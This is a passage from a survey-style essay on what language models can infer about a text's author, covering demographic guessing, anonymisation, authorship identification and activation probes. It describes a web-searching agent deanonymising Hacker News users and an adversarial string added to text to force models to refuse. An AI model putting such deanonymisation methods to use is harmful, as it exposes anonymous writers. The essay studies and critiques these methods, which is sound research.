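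*Hidden Signals in Language* also used Reddit comments, with labels that users had given themselves. It used a small language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained simple classifiers to predict the writer's traits from those numbers, rather than questioning a chat model. The final stage covered over a million comments. Results are reported as "lift", the classifier's macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each group) minus the macro-F1 of always guessing the most common group. The average lift was 0.25 for being female and for being American, and 0.24 for being under 25. Four personality traits had lifts between 0.20 and 0.23.

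These lifts sound larger than they are because they are measured against a constant guess. With two groups of equal size, a constant guess has an F1 of 0.67 for one group and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. A coin toss ignores the text and still has a macro-F1 of 0.50, a lift of 0.17. A lift of 0.25 would mean a macro-F1 of about 0.58. The coin toss would have a smaller lift if the groups were unequal. The averages are also likely to be high because they cover only the combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in earlier runs. Some comments stated the answer outright, with phrases such as "I'm a single male".

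A forum's subject is a poor guide to how much its members reveal about themselves. Forums about feminism were not especially good for predicting gender, while a forum about basic income, where people described their finances and plans, had the highest average lift of any forum. Introversion was harder to detect among teenagers trading short jokes than among people arguing at length about politics.

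### Current models and one teenager

The models in most of these tests are well behind today's best. Lee used the three exam answers about happiness to test several models at or near the frontier in mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 almost always chose the right label for the 17-year-old's formal answer when given three options. When Lee removed the labels and asked for an age, the model gave a range that included 17, or a number within three years of it, in 26% of trials. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17%. Three other models, including xAI's Grok 4.5, never succeeded. Choosing from a list is much easier than estimating an age, and most published tests use lists.

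Context raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. When Lee correctly said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Fable 5's accuracy across all three writers fell from 94% to 69%. A reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but made no detectable difference for the three weakest models.

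The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. DeepSeek V4 was on average 88% confident but only 23% correct, where random matching would get 33%. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was closer to its accuracy, at 64% and 63%, and it sometimes declined to answer. GPT-4o, from the same company two years earlier, was right only 25% of the time, but DeepSeek's result shows that newer models are not always better.

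Lee also told the models the correct answers and asked why they had made their original choices. DeepSeek's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model's, though DeepSeek was the least accurate. Lee concludes that such explanations are plausible text, not a record of how the model reached its answer. The same doubt applies to the explanations that Zaman and Garimella read, although the pattern of Llama's errors independently supports their interpretation. Lee did not give people the same task, so it is unclear whether teachers would have done better.

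### Removing the cues

Anonymisation studies are usually about privacy, but they also show which cues a model relies on, because removing those cues makes its guesses worse. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of altering a text by having a strong language model guess the author's attributes before and after. The methods included masking names and other explicit identifiers, paraphrasing the text, and their own method, which finds the cues that support an inference and rewrites them unless the message needs them.

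| Attribute | Original | Identifiers masked | Paraphrased | Cues rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59.3% | 10.2% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Place of birth | 54.9% | 15.5% | 45.1% | 9.9% |
| Occupation | 57.4% | 34.7% | 51.2% | 20.4% |
| Marital status | 75.7% | 48.6% | 80.6% | 33.8% |
| Education | 76.5% | 64.3% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Age | 50.0% | 37.9% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Gender | 89.0% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 73.2% |
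| Income | 73.6% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 74.5% |

Guesses about location became much less accurate when names were masked. Paraphrasing changed most of the wording but had little effect on guesses about any attribute except place of birth. The model therefore relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. A paraphrase of the message from the ward would still mention the night shifts, and masking names would not change the message because it contains none.

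Models still seem able to infer gender and income after every kind of rewriting, but this may be an effect of base rates. A model with no cues can still guess, and with two genders or a few income bands it will often be right. If 70% of the authors were men, always guessing "man" would be right 70% of the time, so an accuracy of 73% after rewriting would mean that almost no signal was left. Shen and colleagues don't include a constant guess like this in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the models used remaining cues or just guessed.

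The conclusion is also limited because the texts are probably synthetic. Shen and colleagues describe them as Reddit-style question-and-answer pairs from Staab and colleagues' work, and the real profiles from that work were never public. A model that invents a comment by a married teacher may put most of the clues in the content rather than the style, which would make paraphrasing look less effective than it is on human writing. Paraphrasing again made little difference on SynthPAI, whose authors are certainly synthetic.

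*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in accuracy on open models, from around 50% to below 5%. Removing cues could not do this alone, because blind guessing would score above 5% on an attribute such as gender. The method edits the text, but it also adds a string of characters chosen to make the model refuse to answer. The drop is therefore better evidence of how easily a model can be made to refuse than of what the text reveals. Yan and colleagues argue that attributes with few categories can still be guessed after text is anonymised.

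### What people expect a model to infer

People are poor at predicting which attributes a model can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults short texts from the SynthPAI dataset and asked how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. Each text revealed only one of the eight. Participants rated that attribute as likely or very likely to be inferred 48% of the time, while picking at random from the five-point scale would give 40%.

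They did best on location, which they spotted in 67% of cases, and worst on occupation, at 21%. One text said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The participants also expected some inferences that the model could not make. On a second score, which gave equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the other seven, they averaged 0.58. Answering "unlikely" to every question would have scored 0.50. The participants read invented texts by strangers, so the study doesn't show how well people judge what their own writing reveals. They might notice more, because they know which details are true, or less, because those details seem ordinary to them.

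Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The researchers closely examined a sample of 124 rewrites, in which paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least successful, working 37% of the time. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it 63%. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the approaches. Paraphrasing's low ranking is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that it leaves most inferences intact.

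Removing the obvious cue did not always stop the model from guessing correctly. In one text, an automatic tool changed "my wife" to "a family member". The model still guessed that the writer was married, on the grounds that someone with a family was probably at an age when people often are.

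## Can a model name the person who wrote a text?

Language models can sometimes name the author of a text they have never seen, mainly when that person has published a lot of other writing. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, that had never been public. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of them, with no web access and no list of candidates. Random guessing would almost never succeed. But the hit rate doesn't show how much to trust a name the model gives, because it leaves out how often the model gives a name when it shouldn't give one.

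### Memory, candidates and search

When a model names an author from memory, it has only the text and the question, so its training data must have contained enough of the author's writing, under a recognisable name, for it to learn their habits or interests. When a model chooses among candidates, it also gets samples of their writing, which it can compare with the text even if it has never come across any of the candidates. When a model searches the web, it picks out facts about the writer and looks for a real person who fits them, and it may not use writing style at all.

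A model working from memory probably couldn't name the writer of the invented message from the ward, because few nurses on night shifts have published much. A model with essays by twenty students on the same course could do better by looking for places where "a" or "the" is missing. A model searching the web would need one more detail, such as the name of the hospital, but then the night shifts, the course and the four-year-old son might fit only one member of staff.

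### "Truesight"

Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. In an early report of a model naming an author from memory, another user of the forum gave GPT-4's base model a comment of about 300 words by Gwern, followed by an unfinished byline. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to Gwern's name as the next token.

The same user tried a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, and the model gave her name a probability of about 6%. That was some 1,100 times the roughly 0.005% it gave her name after Gwern's comment, so her text was a strong clue too. But the model was more inclined to name Gwern to begin with, and gave Gwern's name a probability of up to 3% even after Barnes's comment. The subject also helped, since only people who commented on LessWrong got substantial probabilities, even though the prompt didn't mention the site.

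LessWrong users call this ability "truesight". *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum, describes it as the ability to infer things about the user, or other latent variables behind a prompt, so the term covers guesses about a writer's age or motives as well as their name. The term is even broader on Gwern's website, where the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists reports of models naming authors alongside tests in which models guess where a photo was taken.

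An informal test of the older GPT-3 covered more people, using newly posted tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. The tester estimated that the model named the right account about 10% of the time, after roughly correcting for tweets that mentioned the account's own name or organisation.

### Kelsey Piper's tests

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, could name her from drafts she had never published. She describes the tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

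| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column about a foreign political comedy, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school student | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not reported |

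Piper turned off the chat product's memory of earlier conversations. To rule out hidden account information, she had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer and ran them herself through the API, the interface programmers use. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that the answer was the same each time. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer, so the ability seems to have improved between the two versions.

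Identifying the writer took about four times as many words of fiction as of the column, perhaps because a novelist writes partly in a narrator's voice. The columnist Megan McArdle had a similar experience. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her as saying that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, but fewer words of a eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed its most specific biographical details.

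Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude failed to identify them. When she pasted in messages that a close friend had written in a private chat channel, Claude named two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. For other passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their social circle. Friends also tend to discuss the same subjects, so the topics could also explain the errors.

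### Replications and misidentifications

In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens tried to rule out topic as a clue. He gave Opus 4.7 two unpublished paragraphs he had written that day about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. He thought the training data contained at most three passing comments connecting him with the sport. The model reliably named him, although he considers himself a very minor internet figure, and he concluded that it must have recognised his style.

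The model had more than the text to go on. Stevens also told it in his request that the writer had published other work and had run similar experiments on Claude, which is true of fairly few people. The model did not name him from the request alone, but the request could have narrowed the candidates enough for weaker clues, such as British phrasing, to identify him. The result was also unstable. Stevens reported a success rate of at least 90% on the first day and about 15% on the next, under what he believed were the same conditions.

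Other people who tried it had mixed results. For some, Claude named better-known writers from the same online community. One blogger from Finland found Claude ranked him as the most likely author of each of several articles, but another Finn in that community said Claude kept attributing his writing to the blogger. Claude may have recognised that the writer was a Finn who covered that community's subjects, then named the best-known person who fit. A third writer had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style.

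Hidden context complicated some of these trials. One tester found that the instructions the chat product sends with each conversation included the user's approximate location. A reader of Piper's article at first got wrong names, then noticed that most came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. Without the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

People are also more likely to report a success than a failure. If a thousand writers try the test and it works for ten, most of the reports may come from those ten.

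### Naming many authors from memory

Desai and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they counted failures as well as successes. Their results on conference reviews also make it unlikely that the anecdotes arose because the model favours a few well-known names. Such a model could look impressive when those people test it, but it couldn't identify who wrote some 8,000 reviews, since a conference reviewer usually writes only a handful. Fable 5.2 must have correctly named many different people.

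Topic is harder to rule out. A review of a paper on an obscure algorithm points to the few people who work on it, and a reviewer may recommend their own papers. The reviewers were also researchers, who tend to publish under their own names. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the training data. A model's answer when asked how familiar it was with a person predicted whether it could identify that person's writing.

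The same model identified the username behind 69% of comments by active Reddit users (those with more than 500 posts over the last year). That is high for short texts, but these users write far more than most people, so the result doesn't extend to someone who posts once, such as a nurse writing about a course.

### Choosing among candidates

Tests with candidates can separate style from topic better, because the researchers choose what to compare. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) contains emails, blogs, film reviews, newspaper articles and research papers. In one task, a model had to decide whether two *Guardian* articles had the same author. To make topic misleading, the researchers chose articles on different topics for the same-author pairs and articles on the same topic for the rest. They used 200 pairs and varied how many had a single author.

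| Pairs by a single author | Precision if a model says "same" every time | GPT-4-turbo, precision | GPT-4-turbo, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 90.2% | 48.7% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 74.2% | 51.3% |
| 50 of 200 | 25% | 45.5% | 55.3% |

Precision and recall here refer to the answer "same author". GPT-4-turbo beat the constant answer every time, so it had learned something about style. Baichuan2, a Chinese model, had not, and although it found 96% of the same-author pairs in the last row, it did so only because it answered "same" for almost every pair. Its precision was therefore exactly 25%.

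GPT-4-turbo's precision halved from the first row to the last because the last row had more different-author pairs that it could wrongly match. Its behaviour hardly changed. The published figures imply that it wrongly matched between 16% and 22% of these pairs in all three rows.

In another task, Wen and colleagues gave models the abstract of a research paper and asked which others in a set of 50, by five authors, were most likely to be by the same person. GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing. A simple search for abstracts with similar meanings, which relies mainly on topic, was right 46% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4-turbo to ignore topic and concentrate on style, its accuracy fell to 53%. This suggests that topic had been helping, but with only ten target papers, the drop amounts to fewer than two of them. The model may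 also have kept using topic despite the instruction.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, found a way to control for topic without relying on the model to follow an instruction. First, a language model rewrites each text as blandly as possible while keeping its meaning. A second model then sees one text by a candidate, in both its bland and original versions, followed by the bland version of the disputed text. The researchers measure how much probability this model gives to the disputed text's actual wording:

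score = log P(t₂ | N(t₂), t₁, N(t₁))

Here t₂ is the disputed text, t₁ is a text by the candidate, and N(t) is the bland version of a text t. The method averages the score over all available texts by each candidate and chooses the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose the disputed text contains "Since two years I work nights", and the bland version is "I have worked nights for two years". If a candidate's example turns "I have lived here for three months" into "Since three months I live here", the model will give the disputed wording a higher probability than if the example were in textbook English. The bland version already supplies the content, so most of the difference between candidates should come from style.

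This method needs no extra training and works with short samples, unlike the eight GPT-2 models that Stropkay and colleagues trained, one for each author. Miralles-González and colleagues tested it on English fan fiction texts of at most 384 tokens, where the author might not be among the candidates. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% for STAR, a program trained on labelled examples to recognise texts by the same author.

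STAR did better where different authors wrote about different topics, while the new method did better on Reddit posts that were all about the same topic. Without the bland versions, the new method's performance dropped sharply when topic gave little clue to the author. So even models far smaller than Claude can identify authors by style to some extent. But these tests supply samples of each candidate's writing, so they don't show that a model can recall a stranger's style from its training.

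### Searching for a person who fits

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied identification that relies mainly on what people say about themselves. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's activity. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as web search, then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time.

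The researchers also tested the agent on real anonymised interviews in which scientists described their work. It suggested names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers had to check the names by hand and judged nine to be correct, but they couldn't be certain.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed pool of candidates. Language models summarised what each account revealed, searched for similar profiles and judged the most promising matches. The system looked for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. It found 45.1% of them with a threshold strict enough for 99% of its matches to be right. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

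Another experiment shows how small facts can together identify someone. The researchers split each Reddit user's activity into two halves, one from a general film forum and the other from several specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using only the user's opinions of films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

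These results probably overstate the danger to someone trying to hide, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page have little reason to be careful about what they post. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the share of people found, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users. That argument is weaker for the 99% figure, because every LinkedIn profile in that test had a matching account to find.

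### What a name is worth

The missing quantity is the false-hit rate, which is how often a model names somebody when it could not have identified the true author. In an example with invented numbers, an employer gives a model 10,000 anonymous posts. The model knows the writing of only 100 of the authors, each of whom wrote one post.

| | Author the model knows | Author it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
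| Posts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Names the right person | 60 | 0 |
| Names the wrong person | 10 | 495 |
| Gives no name | 30 | 9,405 |

The model identifies 60% of the authors it knows and wrongly names somebody for 5% of the rest. Yet only 60 of the 565 names it produces are right, so an employer who trusted one of them would have about an 11% chance of having the right person.

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, which in simpler notation is

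precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of texts whose authors the system could find. T and W are the shares of those texts for which it gives the right name and a wrong name, and F is the false-hit rate on all the others. In the example, π is 0.01, T is 0.6, W is 0.1 and F is 0.05. If the model knew half of the authors, π would be 0.5 and precision would rise to 80%, with no change in the model's ability.

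Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that, if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, a version of their system could find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require F to be around one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if none of the 5,000 produced a false hit, F could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The researchers warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare, and they offer the conclusion as a conjecture.

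We can't calculate a false-hit rate for Piper's name from her tests, because she wrote all five texts in the table. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every thoughtful piece of prose would have got them all right. One reader suggested that Piper often asks models to guess authors, so if Opus 4.7 had learned that from its training data, she would be an obvious guess whenever someone set it the same task. In a small test of this idea, using messages from her friend's chat channel, Claude did name Piper wrongly. But the model also named McArdle and Stevens, so it can't have been giving everyone the same answer.

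Wrong names aren't random, either. When guessing about the chat channel, Claude named the friend's own friends. If someone used a model to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint, it might well name a colleague of the real author, which would make the wrong answer seem plausible.

### Why the stated reasons can be wrong

Piper found that the models' justifications were often nonsense even when the name was right. Claude's justification for its answer on the film review was that people in effective altruism, a movement she has links with, famously love the film *To Be or Not to Be*, a claim she doubts. ChatGPT's justification for her college essay was that it was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. In an earlier case, ChatGPT correctly attributed a Reddit comment to the blogger Scott Alexander but gave him a username that didn't exist.

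Lee's doubt about explanations of wrong guesses also applies to explanations of correct guesses. When a model names an author and then explains why, it generates the explanation from the passage, the name and whatever it has learned about how people justify such guesses.

When a model reasons before it gives a name, it can draw on that reasoning in its answer, and this seems to help. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much reasoning a model did, and in the LinkedIn test more reasoning raised the share of accounts found at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. But the written reasoning may leave out the clue that mattered most.

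Piper suspects that the models respond to tiny habits of style that they can't describe. This is plausible, but neither her tests nor Claude's remark about the film establishes it. Someone could test both explanations. Rewriting the review to be about another film should make the model less likely to name her if the film revealed her identity, and a bland paraphrase should do the same if her style did.

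### What a sound benchmark would need

A good test of naming from memory would use texts that had never been public and fix the list of authors before anyone saw a result. The authors should range from columnists to people who have published nothing, because the second group reveals the false-hit rate. For each well-known author, the test should include texts on the same subjects by people from the same circle. For Piper, these might be unpublished columns by her colleagues and messages from her friends. If the model named Piper for those too, its correct answers on her own texts would mean much less.

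The model should be allowed to give no name, and researchers should report wrong names separately from refusals. They could then use the formula to calculate precision for different values of π. Post-training makes refusals harder to interpret, since a model may decline because it can't identify the author or because it was trained to protect the author's privacy. Piper had to press Claude before it would name the writer of a student's application essay, and Stevens found that the model often responded as if it couldn't do the task.

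The researchers should also test a bland paraphrase of each text, to show how much of the result depends on the author's style. They would need to run every version several times, on different days and with no personal settings or location attached, given how far Stevens's success rate fell overnight. They should also give the texts to people who know the field, since an experienced researcher might name the author of a conference review from its subject and recommended papers alone.

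## Do a model's internal states carry the author's attributes?

Researchers can often use classifiers called probes to predict an author's age, gender or politics from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. But the activations encode the text, so a probe might succeed only because the words reveal the attribute. The best-known probes reached accuracies of 94% to 98% on four attributes, and a program that just counts words and letters does about as well on the same data. Probes have done much worse on conversations with real users.

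### How a probe works

To train a probe that predicts a writer's first language from a model's activations, a researcher would go through five steps:

1. Collect several thousand texts by people whose first language is on record, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Run the model on each text and save its activations at one layer and one position. The usual choice is the last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole text.
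3. Train a logistic classifier to predict the writer's first language from the saved numbers.
4. Score the classifier on the texts set aside.
5. Repeat for every layer.

For a question with two answers, such as whether the writer grew up speaking English, the classifier computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the probability of one of the two answers. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labelled texts and leaves the language model unchanged. In a real model, x has thousands of entries, but suppose for illustration that it had only two, 0.8 and −1.5, and that training had produced weights of 2.0 and −1.0 and a constant of −0.6. The sum would be 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.5, and p would be 0.92. With more than two groups, the researcher can train one classifier per group and choose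 the group with the highest probability.

A probe multiplies a model's activations by weights. Argamon and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to profile bloggers, but with word frequencies instead of activations. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without the wording floor, which is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches from the words alone.

The activations can't contain more information about the writer than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. But the model can make that information easier to find. In "Since two years I work nights", every word is ordinary, and only the combination suggests a second language. A word-counting classifier would need many labelled examples to learn such combinations. If the model learned them in pre-training, its activations might contain a single pattern that represents a second-language writer, which a probe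 could find with fewer examples. A probe that clearly beats the wording floor, rather than just a blind guess, is evidence of this kind of processing.

### Early probes on real people's posts

Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, probed RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of models that fill in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. Their texts, all by real people, were Trustpilot reviews labelled with the reviewer's gender and age group (under 35 or over 45), and posts from Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy labelled with gender. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, and its input was the average activation over all the tokens in a text.

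The results depended heavily on who was writing. With the larger version of RoBERTa, the probe's F1 for gender was 80.7 out of 100 on Facebook posts by public figures, but 57.3 on posts by members of Congress. Women wrote two-thirds of the public figures' posts and one-quarter of the politicians' posts. If the samples kept those proportions and the scores are unweighted averages of the F1 scores for each gender, guessing by coin toss would score about 49 on the public figures' posts and 47 on the politicians'. The probe therefore found little about gender in the politicians' posts.

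DeBERTa did much better than RoBERTa on a grammar task, but probes for gender and age worked no better on DeBERTa. More pre-training text did raise scores, by about 13 points on average between models trained on a million words and one trained on about 30 billion. Most of the gain came in the last step up in training text, and there was no sign of levelling off. Training RoBERTa further on tasks such as answering questions or detecting sentiment added no information about authors and sometimes erased what the last few layers held about them.

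Lauscher and colleagues concluded that the models do encode gender and age, but that this information is more spread out than information about grammar and remains hard for models to learn. Their conclusion applies to models small enough to run on a single graphics processor in 2022. The researchers compared the attributes with grammar but did not measure how well the wording alone predicts them, so even the 80.7 might come from the words.

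### Role-played users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher scores for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. The researchers used probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them.

The researchers could not find real conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an invented user. For a male user, the instructions included the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could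 not determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it.

To read an attribute, Chen and colleagues added the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message. They recorded the activations at the sentence's last token and trained logistic classifiers on 80% of the conversations. On the other 20%, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. These figures are probably slightly inflated, because they chose the best layer using the same conversations on which they measured accuracy.

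The added sentence is almost a question about the user, so high accuracy at that point doesn't show that the model had inferred the user's gender while answering a question about, say, travel. A second set of probes is better evidence, because Chen and colleagues trained them on the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. They called these control probes because they also used them to steer the model. The control probes were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%.

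Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes inferred age group, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. This is no evidence that the probes could tell real users apart, because the participants were very similar. All 19 had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34, while the adult category ran from 18 to 64. Assuming that neither of the other two was over 64, a program that always answered "adult", "college" and "male" would have been right 81% of the time, and one that answered "female" instead of "male" would have been right 86% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the probes' accuracy was 70.4% for the men and 58.6% for the women.

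### Counting words instead

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured the wording floor for the role-played conversations. Garg counted the single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters in each conversation, giving more weight to rarer ones, and trained a linear classifier on these counts without using a language model.

| Attribute | Commonest group | Wording floor | Probe after added sentence | Probe after user's message |
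|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender (2 groups) | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education (3 groups) | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status (3 groups) | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every score in the fourth column lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and every score in the last column is below the floor. The probes add almost nothing compared with the second column of figures, though they look impressive compared with the first.

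To put such comparisons on one scale, Garg defines a normalised score:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the words alone, and a score of 1 means that it recovers everything the text can reveal. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these conversations, so he set it to 1, which can only make a positive score lower. For gender, the score is

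(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg gives a normalised score of 0.27, calculated from unrounded accuracies. This means the probe recovers about a quarter of the small gap between the floor and a perfect score. But the floor's confidence interval runs from 0.89, which would give a score of 0.45, to 0.94, which would give 0. Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies when the gap is this small.

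Some other well-known probe results hold up under the same method. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a word-counting classifier trained and tested in the same way was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The probes' normalised score was 0.94.

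Word counts reveal so much about the invented users partly because each generating model has its own way of portraying a type of person. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Education may be the clearest case, because GPT-4 usually failed to identify a user's education level, yet word counts predicted the label 97% of the time. A classifier with thousands of labelled examples can learn what GPT-3.5 tends to write when it is simulating a high-school graduate, whether or not real graduates write that way.

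Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user, because the conversations were designed to make the attributes visible. Llama-2-Chat may well infer that a user is a woman from a mention of her husband, as a reader would, but a probe that detected only the mention would be just as accurate.

Training a probe on one model's conversations and testing it on another's would be a better test, because the floors are lower. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations still classified 94% of Llama-2-Chat's correctly, its normalised score would be 0.75. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both sources together, so no such figure exists yet.

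### Does accuracy that rises with depth rule out the words?

Chen and colleagues considered whether their probes were only detecting words. They argued against this because accuracy generally increased from the early layers to the later ones, which they suggested should not happen if the probes were only picking up the raw text.

The rise in accuracy across layers is weaker evidence than it seems that the model forms a representation of the user, because the activations were recorded at the last token. Before the first layer, the activations there represent only the word "is", so they are the same for every conversation. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens. Accuracy must therefore start near chance and rise, whether the layers are forming a representation of the user or only collecting revealing words such as "my husband" and "prom dress".

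Other studies fit this explanation. Lauscher and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, so the words were available to their probe from the first layer, and depth made much less difference. Higher layers tended to be somewhat better, but in one version of DeBERTa the lower layers often did best. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on a 28-layer Llama model were 98.8% accurate at detecting whether a text used wording associated with women or with men, and 71.7% accurate at detecting the gender of the name signed at the end. Both accuracies peaked at layer 5, so a probe can detect a property of the wording almost perfectly from an early layer.

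Layer depth could still be informative if probes in the later layers were more accurate than predictions from the wording alone. In the role-played conversations, predictions from wording are already too accurate for such a difference to be visible.

### Age in a recurrent state

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for authors' attributes in a different kind of internal state. Most chat models store separate numbers for every earlier token, so longer conversations use more memory. Some newer models also compress the conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, which they update with every token. A service could keep this block after a conversation ends and use it when the same person returns.

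The researchers ran Qwen3.5-2B, a small model of this type, on comments by the 300 invented authors in SynthPAI. They sampled 8,192 numbers from each author's state, less than 0.2% of the total, and trained a simple predictor on some authors to estimate the ages of the others. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. Its estimates were within five years of the true age for 48% of the authors, compared with 24% when guessing the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

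The median guess ignores the text, and the study gives no result for a predictor trained on the comments' words. An invented 62-year-old may well mention retirement or grandchildren, so word counts alone might bring the error well below 11.3 years. If word counts brought it down to about 6.6, the model's internal state would only have preserved the wording, whereas if they brought it only to 9, the model would have made age easier to read than it is in the comments. This would be easy to measure because the SynthPAI comments and labels are public.

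The missing floor matters less for the question Fu and colleagues asked. They were concerned with an attacker who can see part of the stored state but not the conversation. It makes no difference to that attacker whether the state contains an inferred age or traces of the word "grandchildren".

They also found that such information can leak without anyone reading the state. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, another model with a recurrent state, sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the stored state affects which ones. This changes how long the computation takes and therefore how much power the graphics processor draws over time. The researchers estimated the ages of 60 authors from power readings taken while the model processed the same public text for each of them. The average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. In a more realistic set-up,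 where the service kept all the stored data from each conversation, the error was 9.6 years. Both attacks needed repeated requests and calibration in the same session.

These results show that the authors' earlier comments still affected the model's computation when it moved on to other text. They don't show that age was the reason, because authors of different ages also write about different topics, and the lingering effect of those topics could produce the same pattern.

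### Political outlook

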